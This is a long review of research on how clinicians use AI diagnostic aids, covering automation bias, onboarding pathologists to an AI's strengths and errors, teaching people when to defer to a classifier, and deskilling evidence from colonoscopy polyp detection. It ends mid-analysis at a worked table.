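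An explanation helps a clinician judge advice only if it looks less convincing when the advice is wrong, and some explanations don't. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a survey of six radiology experts, who trusted an incorrect prediction more when it came with an explanation. The program explained its predictions by describing visual features of the image and showing typical examples of them, which apparently made its mistakes more plausible.

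Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) had better results in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, where an algorithm selected examples to teach people how an AI system diagnoses a collapsed lung. Medical experts who saw these examples could predict the AI's diagnoses, and they were more likely to endorse a diagnosis when it was right than when it was wrong. The study directly tested knowledge that radiologists in interviews only claim to have, so it is more informative than a question about trust.

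*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) reviewed 13 experiments that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Another review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging, though greater trust is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted the AI too little.

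### What a single session can show about learning

Most of these experiments put clinicians in the position of someone in her first hours with a new tool.

| Experiment | Practice with the AI beforehand | Cases with AI advice, per person | Where the wrong advice came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | None | 8 | Experts wrote it, for 2 of 8 cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 10 cases, all with correct advice | 40 | Researchers planted it, in 12 of 40 cases |
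| Agarwal and colleagues | 50 examples of the AI's output | 30 to 120 | The AI's own errors |

The experiment by Gaube and colleagues is useful for testing how persuasive wrong advice is, but it cannot test whether clinicians learn where a particular system fails. The researchers told participants that the whole study would take 10 to 15 minutes, which left little time for learning. They also decided at random which two X-rays each doctor saw with wrong advice, so CHEST-AI, the supposed source of the advice for the group with the AI label, had no error pattern to learn. A doctor could catch a mistake only by examining the X-ray.

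The high share of wrong advice also exaggerates the total harm. In the mammography experiment, the experienced radiologists were right in about 71% of the 40 cases and the inexperienced ones in about 62%. If the AI had been wrong in 5% of cases instead of 30%, and readers had responded the same way, the figures would have been about 80% and 77%, a gap of three points instead of nine. However, clinicians might respond differently to an AI that is rarely wrong, and the long experience of the ImageChecker's users suggests that they would check it less.

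Agarwal and colleagues used a real system with real errors and gave radiologists more practice than most studies do. The radiologists got faster as they went along but no more accurate. Yu and colleagues note that they could not analyse whether individual radiologists got better at using the AI, because the conditions were in random order. Neither study can show what effect a few months of daily use, with news of what happened to the patients, would have had.

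Records from ordinary practice cover a longer period than experiments do, but they lack the correct answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced a program for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive results in the first year. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. An experiment in the first week would have found radiologists responding to the program very differently from an experiment in the second year.

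As with the British readers of AI chest X-ray results, the fall could reflect either learning or automation bias, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open. Agreement rates alone cannot settle it. In their data, radiologists who moved the pointer over 8% of the alerts and those who moved it over 45% both agreed with 81% of the positive results, although perhaps the first group was ignoring the program and the second was checking it carefully. Radiologists in between agreed with 91%.

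Later scans of the same patients are not much help in deciding whether the radiologist or the program was right. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the program had not marked, the radiologist and the program agreed in 54% of the later scans that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot, just as antibiotics can make a correct sepsis alert look false.

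### Giving the AI and the radiologist separate jobs

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both the Agarwal and the Yu studies, and the physician Eric Topol argued in an editorial in *Radiology* that radiologists and AI should share fewer decisions. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

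They propose three arrangements. In the first, the AI does preparatory work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the hospital divides the cases so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two work together on the rest. An AI system might clear normal X-rays, for example, and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

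Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence for dividing cases between AI and radiologists. They calculated who should decide about each patient, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time (about $10 a patient) and the cost of a missed diagnosis. When the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. If a missed diagnosis was costly enough, the best division for one common abnormality gave radiologists about half the cases, mostly without AI advice. This led to better decisions than giving radiologists every case and cut the cost of their time by about half.

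By the same calculation, radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should see the AI's prediction in about 79% of cases, even at a cost of $10,000 per missed diagnosis. The case for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the radiologists' mistakes being permanent. Agarwal and colleagues say it would take other experiments or longer studies to find out whether training or experience can correct these mistakes. They also doubt that the result necessarily holds for generative AI. The ophthalmologists gained almost 15 percentage points from seeing AI suggestions after making their own diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule against combining clinicians and AI.

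Separating the AI's work from the radiologist's would not remove its influence on her either. If she reads only the X-rays that an AI system did not clear, she knows before looking that each one is suspicious. If she starts from an AI summary of the patient's records, she has to rely on it to include whatever matters, and an omission is as hard to notice as a missing prompt.

Clearing normal X-rays automatically would also make the AI's misses even harder to discover. At present, a radiologist sometimes finds a cancer that the AI missed, and she and her colleagues learn something about the AI's weaknesses. If nobody reads the cleared X-rays, the hospital has to find those misses by checking a sample or following patients for years.

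Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes, with openly published results, and they expect hospitals to mix the three arrangements. Their proposal makes most sense where a hospital has already counted the AI's errors on each kind of case, because the hospital can then decide in advance when to rely on the AI, and radiologists don't have to decide scan by scan. A hospital without those counts would have to divide up the cases by the AI's overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to which patients it should not handle alone.

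## Teaching clinicians where a system fails: onboarding in pathology and related experiments

Clinicians learn an AI system's tendencies mostly by working with it, which is slow and teaches them much more about false alarms than about misses. The developer may have tested the system on thousands of cases with known answers before any clinician uses it, so in principle an hour of onboarding could teach clinicians what they might otherwise need years to learn. But such instruction can also backfire. Some readers used the list of common false prompts in PROMAM's training package to decide which prompts to skip.

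Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, also learn to use AI by trial and error if nobody teaches them. AIhub's *AI can help doctors work faster but trust is crucial* (2022) quotes Martin Lindvall, who studied pathologists using an AI tool. He says most begin by looking at the AI's suggestions but ignoring them, then use the tool more as they gain confidence. However, using it more does not show that they have learned when it is right.

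### What pathologists wanted to know

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know in advance what the AI was like in general, as well as the reasons for its individual predictions. They compared this general knowledge to what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

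Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) sort these requests into four groups in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, a later case study of the same project.

| Topic | Examples of what pathologists wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Strengths and limits | How accurate is it overall, and on tissue that people find hard to grade? |
| Information used | Does it take account of the patient's history? |
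| Medical point of view | Whose diagnoses did it learn from, and does it grade strictly or leniently? |
| Design purpose | Did the developers put more weight on finding every cancer or on avoiding false alarms? |

Knowing how strict an assistant is helps a clinician decide how much weight to give its grades. If it tends to grade cancers as more severe than they are, the clinician can give less weight to a severe grade and more to a mild one. British mammogram readers knew about similar tendencies in one another.

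The developers could not answer many of the questions. For instance, they could not say how well the AI graded crushed tissue, because they had paid experts to label only the cancer grades and not which samples were crushed. They put off the extra labelling because of its cost, until the AI stopped improving and they needed the same labels to find its weak points. The AI also made mistakes no pathologist would make, such as calling one half of a gland cancerous and the other half healthy. Different engineers knew about different mistakes like these, and nobody had a full list.

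### From figures to a rule

Even when the developers had figures on the AI's performance, pathologists did not know what to do with them. Radiologists have similar trouble. For *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), researchers asked 28 radiologists to estimate the chance that a woman had breast cancer without seeing her mammogram. They told the radiologists how common breast cancer was in a group of women, how often an imaginary detection tool marked cancers, how often it marked healthy women, and whether it had marked this woman's mammogram.

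If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool marks all 5 along with 5% of the healthy women, a marked woman has about a 9% chance of having cancer. Across all the combinations in the experiment, the radiologists' estimates of this chance were on average 30 percentage points too high. They overestimated it even when a tool that never missed a cancer had marked nothing and the chance was therefore zero.

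The task was artificial, because some of the hypothetical tools flagged 95% of healthy women, and only three of the radiologists specialised in mammography. But the radiologists had all the information they needed to answer correctly, so giving clinicians accurate figures is evidently not enough to teach them what a result means.

Cai and colleagues therefore turned their figures into a rule. Pathologists sort prostate cancers into grade groups by severity, and the team found that the AI was particularly good at telling group 1, the mildest, from group 2. General pathologists sometimes put group 1 cancers in group 2. The onboarding slides told pathologists to consider the AI's answer carefully when they were unsure between the two groups and the AI's answer was group 1.

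A pathologist can apply this rule because she knows when she is unsure and can see the AI's output. She could not apply a figure for the AI's accuracy on group 1 cancers, because she does not yet know whether the cancer in front of her belongs to that group. However, the rule covers only the AI's strengths and does not help her spot its mistakes.

The team used the slides in an experiment that Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*. Twenty pathologists graded 240 biopsies with and without the AI, and agreed with specialists more often when they had it. All of them had seen the slides, so the experiment cannot show how much the onboarding added. When 17 of them later said what they remembered from the onboarding, eight did not mention the rule, although the team had sent everyone a short reminder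 each week.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists who mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Pathologists who did not | 69% | 72% |

The pathologists who mentioned the rule gained seven points from the AI, and the others gained three. The rule may have caused the difference, but conscientious pathologists may be better at remembering slides and at using an AI system. Some may also have remembered the rule because it had helped them. Cai and colleagues made the comparison only after the experiment and say it cannot establish a cause.

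One pathologist said the material was hard to absorb before seeing how the tools worked, and another wished they had reread it after a couple of weeks of use. A single session before the first case is probably the wrong time to teach most of what clinicians need to know.

### Choosing examples by algorithm

Producing one rule for pathologists took a team of engineers, designers and doctors. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to automate part of this work with an algorithm that chooses which cases to teach.

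They assume that people decide whether to trust an AI system by remembering similar cases. In their mathematical model, the learner starts with a habit, such as deferring to the AI when unsure. Each teaching case changes what she does on similar cases, and she follows the habit on the rest. A number called the radius sets how similar the cases must be.

The algorithm needs a collection of cases with known answers, the AI's answers, and an estimate of how often the learner would be wrong on each case by herself. It starts with no teaching cases and keeps adding the case and radius that most reduce the total loss:

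total loss = the sum, over all cases, of the loss from the learner's decision after teaching

If a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the total loss is just the number of mistakes.

Suppose a radiologist always follows her AI tool. One possible teaching case is a scan with a surgical scar, which closely resembles 60 other scans. The tool is wrong on 30 of those 60, while she would be wrong on only 6, so teaching her to ignore the tool on such scans would prevent 24 mistakes. With a larger radius, the lesson might cover 300 scans, of which the tool gets 40 wrong and she would get 45 wrong, so it would add five mistakes. The algorithm would choose the smaller radius, then recalculate before looking for the next case, because she would learn very little from another scan with a scar.

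Adding cases one at a time does not always produce the best set. But Mozannar and colleagues prove that if the same choice, AI or person, is right for every case within each radius, the resulting set removes at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as much loss as the best set of the same size would. This guarantee applies to the learner in the model, and real people may not learn that way.

In the teaching session, the learner answers each chosen case and then sees the correct answer and the AI's. Next she sees one case just inside the edge of the group and one just outside it, where the opposite choice is right. Finally, she writes a rule for when to trust the AI.

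Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 online workers, not recruited as clinicians, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, which made its error pattern unusually clear. One group of 50 learned from nine cases chosen by the algorithm, another group learned from cases chosen by an older method, and a third group had no teaching.

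The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. The group taught with the new method scored almost the same as the untaught group (58.2 against 57.6). The comparison favored the untaught group, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught workers did better than the untaught workers on questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but worse on questions they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

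Only half of the workers taught with the new method wrote down correct lessons, for example that the AI was bad at questions about a certain topic. Those who did scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. As with the pathologists who remembered the rule, the better learners may also have been better at the task. Even workers with correct lessons often failed to follow them.

In one set of simulations of the method, an untaught learner was 16.7 percentage points less accurate than someone who always made the best choice between AI and person. Thirty teaching cases cut this gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had information about where the learner tended to go wrong, but only to 13.5 points when it did not. A hospital that wanted to teach this way would therefore need to measure its clinicians' errors as well as the AI's.

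### Describing the cases in words

Since so many workers could not put the lesson into words, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software do it for them. They began by recording people's decisions without an AI system, and then how often other untrained decisions relied on one. A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar lists. The algorithm then searched for regions, groups of similar images on which people's usual habits served them badly. For each region it chose one of two rules, to use the AI or to ignore it, and it tried to make the gain as large as possible:

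gain = mistakes people make in the region with their usual habits − mistakes they would make by following the rule

The search favours regions that are not too small or too large and where one rule is right for most of the images. It discards any region whose gain is too small to justify a lesson.

A language model then writes a short description of what sets each region apart, using captions for 15 images from inside the region and five from outside. The software looks for an image outside the region that fits the description well and one inside that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to exclude the first and include the second. In one example, the language model described a region as highways at night. The software found a picture of a busy city street at night, and after further revision the description specified that the highway was uncongested.

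The participants were again online workers, who had to decide whether blurred pictures taken from a car contained a traffic light. About 50 people took part in each arm.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI, no teaching | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, taught with described regions | 82.6% |
| Person with AI, taught with an older method and no descriptions | 80.4% |
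| Person with AI, no teaching, a recommendation shown during the test | 81.4% |
| Person with AI, taught with described regions and shown recommendations | 79.9% |

Teaching with described regions raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points compared with no teaching. The older method did not improve accuracy significantly, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the new lessons did more than give people practice. That conclusion is shaky because the two taught groups differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Practice with immediate feedback may explain much of the benefit.

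In a second experiment, people answered exam questions with advice from a language model. They were right 52.8% of the time alone and 75.0% with the AI. Teaching made no difference, with 74.4% right among those who received it. The researchers suggest that the AI's written explanations often already revealed its uncertainty. The AI was also so much better than the participants that they had less to gain from learning when to ignore it.

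Before using the AI on the traffic pictures, everyone, taught or not, saw a card saying that it was right on 62% of pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% of pictures with none. But people who can't tell whether a picture contains a traffic light don't know which figure applies. The pathologists' rule avoided this problem because it was based on their own doubt.

Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes the method as a radiology onboarding system. In it, Sontag, who helped develop the method, suggests that doctors may one day have to complete similar training before they use AI. But neither study involved medical images or tested clinicians. Doctors know much more about their material than online workers know about blurred street images. That knowledge might help doctors understand a description, or it might leave them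 with less to learn from it.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that developers tell users in writing how a system performs on particular groups of cases, using what the developers learned while testing it.

### Errors that people can learn

Some error patterns are too complicated to teach in a few sentences. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes it easy or hard to learn an AI system's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

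Paid online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Players had no way to judge the objects on their own, so they could make money only by working out when Marvin was wrong. They saw the result after every round.

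In one version, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds she realised that colour did not matter, and she chose correctly from then on. On average, the players also improved gradually.

They earned more when one description, such as red squares, covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible explanations to rule out.

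Players had even more trouble when some of Marvin's errors were random. When Marvin was usually wrong about one kind of object and always right about the rest, players improved with time. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, they barely improved, and only about half made the best choice. The payments may have contributed. Accepting an answer that was right 85% of the time earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players gained little by learning to do it.

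These results probably represent a best case for learning. Players got immediate feedback, which clinicians seldom get about a system's misses, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying.

Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random to a person who sees different features from those the software uses. PROMAM's prompts on calcified arteries looked erratic to radiologists for this reason. When nobody can express the rule behind such errors in terms clinicians recognise, clinicians can at best learn from onboarding how often to expect an error.

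The researchers advise developers choosing between two about equally accurate models to pick the one with more predictable errors, and suggest that it may be worth giving up a little accuracy for this. They also advise care with updates. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people sometimes did worse with a more accurate version of an AI system because it made new mistakes on cases where they had learned to trust it. Onboarding material can therefore go out of date whenever the software changes. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes in its abstract that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error.

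### Warning people that a tool is fallible

Many hospitals lack the data to teach users a tool's error pattern, but anyone can warn them that the tool makes mistakes. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested such warnings in three experiments with 40 people each. The participants, recruited at a university, had no medical training, so the researchers first taught them to recognise a few masses that had been pasted into normal mammograms.

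A detection tool supposedly drew red boxes on suspicious areas. When a mass was present, the box was in the right place 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20% of the time, and missing the other 20%. A box also appeared on a quarter of the mammograms without a mass.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The others read that the boxes are likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning had no measurable effect. Both groups missed more cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when it was in the right one.

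The second experiment used much stronger language. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, and the other read that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when the box marked healthy tissue. It did not miss significantly more cancers when the box was right. In the third experiment, 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer instead of half. The strong warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers.

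The comparison group had been told to rely on the boxes, so some of the difference may have come from that encouragement, not the warning. Participants in the second experiment also spent less than two seconds on each mammogram on average, so they were hardly reading it as a radiologist would.

The warned participants clearly did not ignore the boxes as they were told to, because they still found cancers more often when a box marked them. If they had ignored the boxes, they would have lost the benefit of the correct ones.

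The strong warning did not help people find cancers in either experiment when no box appeared. ImageChecker users had trouble in the same situation, because a film without prompts reassured them too much. A warning that marks are often wrong gives a reader reason to doubt the marks, but not to look harder at an unmarked image. Kunar and Watson recommend training that shows clinicians the kinds of case in which a tool can be wrong, and say that their results need to be repeated with clinicians.

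### What regulators ask for

The Professional Standards Authority oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the United Kingdom and social workers in England. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how to guide professionals who use AI, which Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*. Participants felt strongly that training should be mandatory and continue throughout a career. Everyone would learn the same basics before qualifying, and later training would cover the technology used in each service. Participants wanted the training to explain the limitations of AI and include case studies showing how general standards apply to particular tools.

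These opinions come from one workshop, and the report does not present them as formal recommendations. The participants included 17 users of health and social care services and 16 regulators. The organisers did not invite professionals who use AI, because they were consulting that group separately. The workshop therefore did not include clinicians like the pathologist who found the onboarding slides hard to absorb before she had used the tool.

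Smith and colleagues also report support at the workshop for the idea that frontline staff should not carry sole responsibility for risks that come from the whole system. Training could lead to more unfair blame if a hospital treats a completed course as proof that a clinician should have caught the AI's mistake. A course that did not teach her which cancers the tool misses would not have prepared her to catch them.

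The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required organisations that use AI to ensure their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening that duty. For high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, the 2024 text also required that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is the easiest of these to teach, but the mild warning in Kunar and Watson's first experiment provided it and had no effect. To teach clinicians a particular product's limitations, a hospital needs to know how often it fails on each kind of case, and the developers of the prostate assistant did not have those figures until they paid for the extra labels.

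## Polyp detection in colonoscopy: does the skill needed to check the AI survive its use?

Onboarding can tell clinicians where an AI system tends to fail, but they still have to notice when it fails on a particular patient. To do that, they must be able to judge the case independently, and daily use of the system might weaken that ability. Researchers call the loss of an unaided skill deskilling. Doctors who perform colonoscopies are a good group in which to study it because many of them work with AI on some days and without it on others.

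In a colonoscopy, the doctor (an endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it, searching the wall for polyps. Some of these growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so she removes them. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. In *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* (2025), commercial systems marked a polyp a median of 0.48 seconds after it appeared, while endoscopists took 2.20 seconds to press a key. But the software can only mark what the camera shows, so it cannot find a polyp behind a fold if the endoscopist never looks there.

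### Dozens of false boxes

Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, found about 27 false boxes per examination in 40 recorded examinations. The bowel wall caused 88% of them, and the rest came from the bowel's contents, such as bubbles and stool. Endoscopists dismissed most of the false boxes immediately. Fewer than two per examination needed a closer look, which took about five seconds each.

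An endoscopist therefore sees more false alarms in one examination than the radiologist in the earlier screening example saw in two weeks, so she can quickly learn what they look like. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* reports that more than 90% last less than half a second, and that nobody knows whether ignoring the briefest alerts would mean missing real polyps. Endoscopists still find the false alarms tiring. In a 2023 survey cited by *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, more than 80% of gastroenterologists were concerned about excessive false alerts.

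In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues tracked the eyes of 21 people, ten of them novices, as they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, once with the software's boxes and once without. Participants looked at a false box for only 44% of the time it was on the screen, and for 25% if it lasted less than a second. Novices looked at false boxes for longer than experienced participants.

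### Where the eyes go

The software in that experiment detected polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds, but the participants took about three seconds with or without its help. They found the same number of polyps either way, typically 16 of 17. But with the software's boxes, they mistook normal tissue for a polyp a median of six times instead of four.

The typical distance their gaze travelled also fell, by about 6% with the software on and by about 11% in the videos that contained only false boxes. Troya and colleagues suspect that participants were waiting for a box to appear. A shorter gaze path doesn't necessarily mean a worse search, and these participants missed no more polyps than before. But they were watching videos that somebody else had filmed, and nearly all the polyps were easy enough for them to find.

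Other research suggests that gaze matters in real examinations. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the screen tend to find more polyps. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial of a system that guides endoscopists' gaze towards the edges. Endoscopists found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with this guidance and 39.2% without it. If detection software instead keeps their gaze in one place, they could miss some polyps.

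The polyps most at risk of being missed would be those the software fails to mark, and many of these are also hard for people to see. In the eye-tracking experiment, four of the five polyps that the software took longest to detect were also among the five that unaided participants took longest to find. The ImageChecker and its readers had a similar overlap in the cancers they missed.

### Four Polish centres, before and after AI

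The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma / all her colonoscopies

The adenoma detection rate is useful for studying deskilling because nobody has to know which adenomas an endoscopist missed. If two groups of patients are alike, about the same share of each has adenomas, so a lower detection rate in one group suggests that she overlooked more of them there. The rate also matters to patients because each additional percentage point is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer between examinations, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026).

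*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the software on automatically on some days and left it off on others, so their 19 endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the software was introduced with those from three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre while people got used to the software.

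| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause.

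The endoscopists may have missed mainly smaller growths. They found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas, the large or more abnormal ones, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before the AI was introduced and eight after. But these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

### Other explanations for the fall

The two periods differed in more than the software. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each examination took or, for more than a third of patients, why the doctor had ordered it.

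The detection rate with AI switched on gives some support to these explanations. At 25.3%, it was about three points lower than the unaided rate before AI arrived, which is odd if the software helps. The gap could be due to chance, but fewer adenomas among the patients or more hurried examinations would have lowered both rates measured after AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that deskilling lowers the unaided rate in randomised trials, which makes AI look more helpful than it is. That could be true, but to explain these figures, deskilling would also have had to outweigh the software's help when it was on.

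Most of the fall came from the two centres that started with the highest rates. One went from 39.7% to 27.6% and the other from 29.4% to 21.0%, while the remaining two fell by about one and four percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that luck in the first measurement could explain why the best centres fell furthest. The same was true of the ImageChecker's best readers. Luck explains the fall in all four centres combined less well, unless the first three months happened to be a good period overall.

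The endoscopists also had little time to lose their skill. On average, each did only about 39 colonoscopies with AI in the period analysed, plus a share of those the researchers excluded. That seems too few to erase decades of practice, but it could be enough to change their habits, so that they came to expect boxes and searched less actively on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians may become less motivated and less focused. Endoscopists could probably recover from a lapse in attention much faster than from a loss of ability.

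In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the endoscopists may have redirected their skill instead of losing it. If software reliably detects polyps, an endoscopist can concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall and deciding what to remove. They consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails. The Polish study gives little support to this idea, because better exposure of the wall should have raised the detection rate.

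In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raise the problem of serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. AI does little to help endoscopists find these lesions, and the Polish study's detection rate excluded most of them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that deskilling might be worse for serrated lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

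### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian study found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than at least one adenoma.

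| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp after they stopped using the AI were 0.93 times the odds before they started (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller fall is still possible. The two studies also used different measures, so if the Polish endoscopists mainly overlooked adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian study would not have detected the same loss.

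The timing also differed. The Polish endoscopists were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once endoscopists stop using the software. The Norwegian experts also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Endoscopists at a hospital in Yokohama alternated between working with and without AI for three years, because only half the rooms had it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from the hospital and found no decline in unaided detection. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. This is evidence against a steady loss of skill, but improvement from three years of practice might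 have hidden some deskilling, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the Yokohama data found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, when they worked without AI. They suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The Yokohama team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the counts for the two groups, which had 2,356 patients each. There were 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, but the numbers of high-grade adenomas were close, at 79 and 72. The percentages in the dispute make the adenoma gap look larger, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, a total that AI increases by revealing more small ones.

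The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The reply points out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists would hardly have needed AI to see them, and concludes that the groups of patients probably differed. That is plausible, because the researchers matched the groups on recorded characteristics instead of assigning patients at random.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal. Together with the results from Norway and Japan, the fall in detection in the Polish study is better evidence of a short-term change in attention than of a permanent loss of skill, and it may be unrelated to AI.

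### Why a weaker search is hard to notice

Even a temporary lapse matters if it also happens while the software is on. To find a polyp that the software missed, an endoscopist has to search the screen herself, which takes the same skill she uses without AI.

Suppose 100 adenomas come into view and the software marks 90 of them. The endoscopist accepts every correct box. Without help, she recognises 75% of adenomas, and the same share of those the software leaves unmarked. Now suppose her unaided recognition falls by a fifth, to 60%.

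| | Before the lapse | After the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas the software marks | 90 | 90 |
| Unmarked adenomas she finds | 7.5 | 6 |
| Adenomas they both miss | 2.5 | 4 |
| Total found | 97.5 | 96 |

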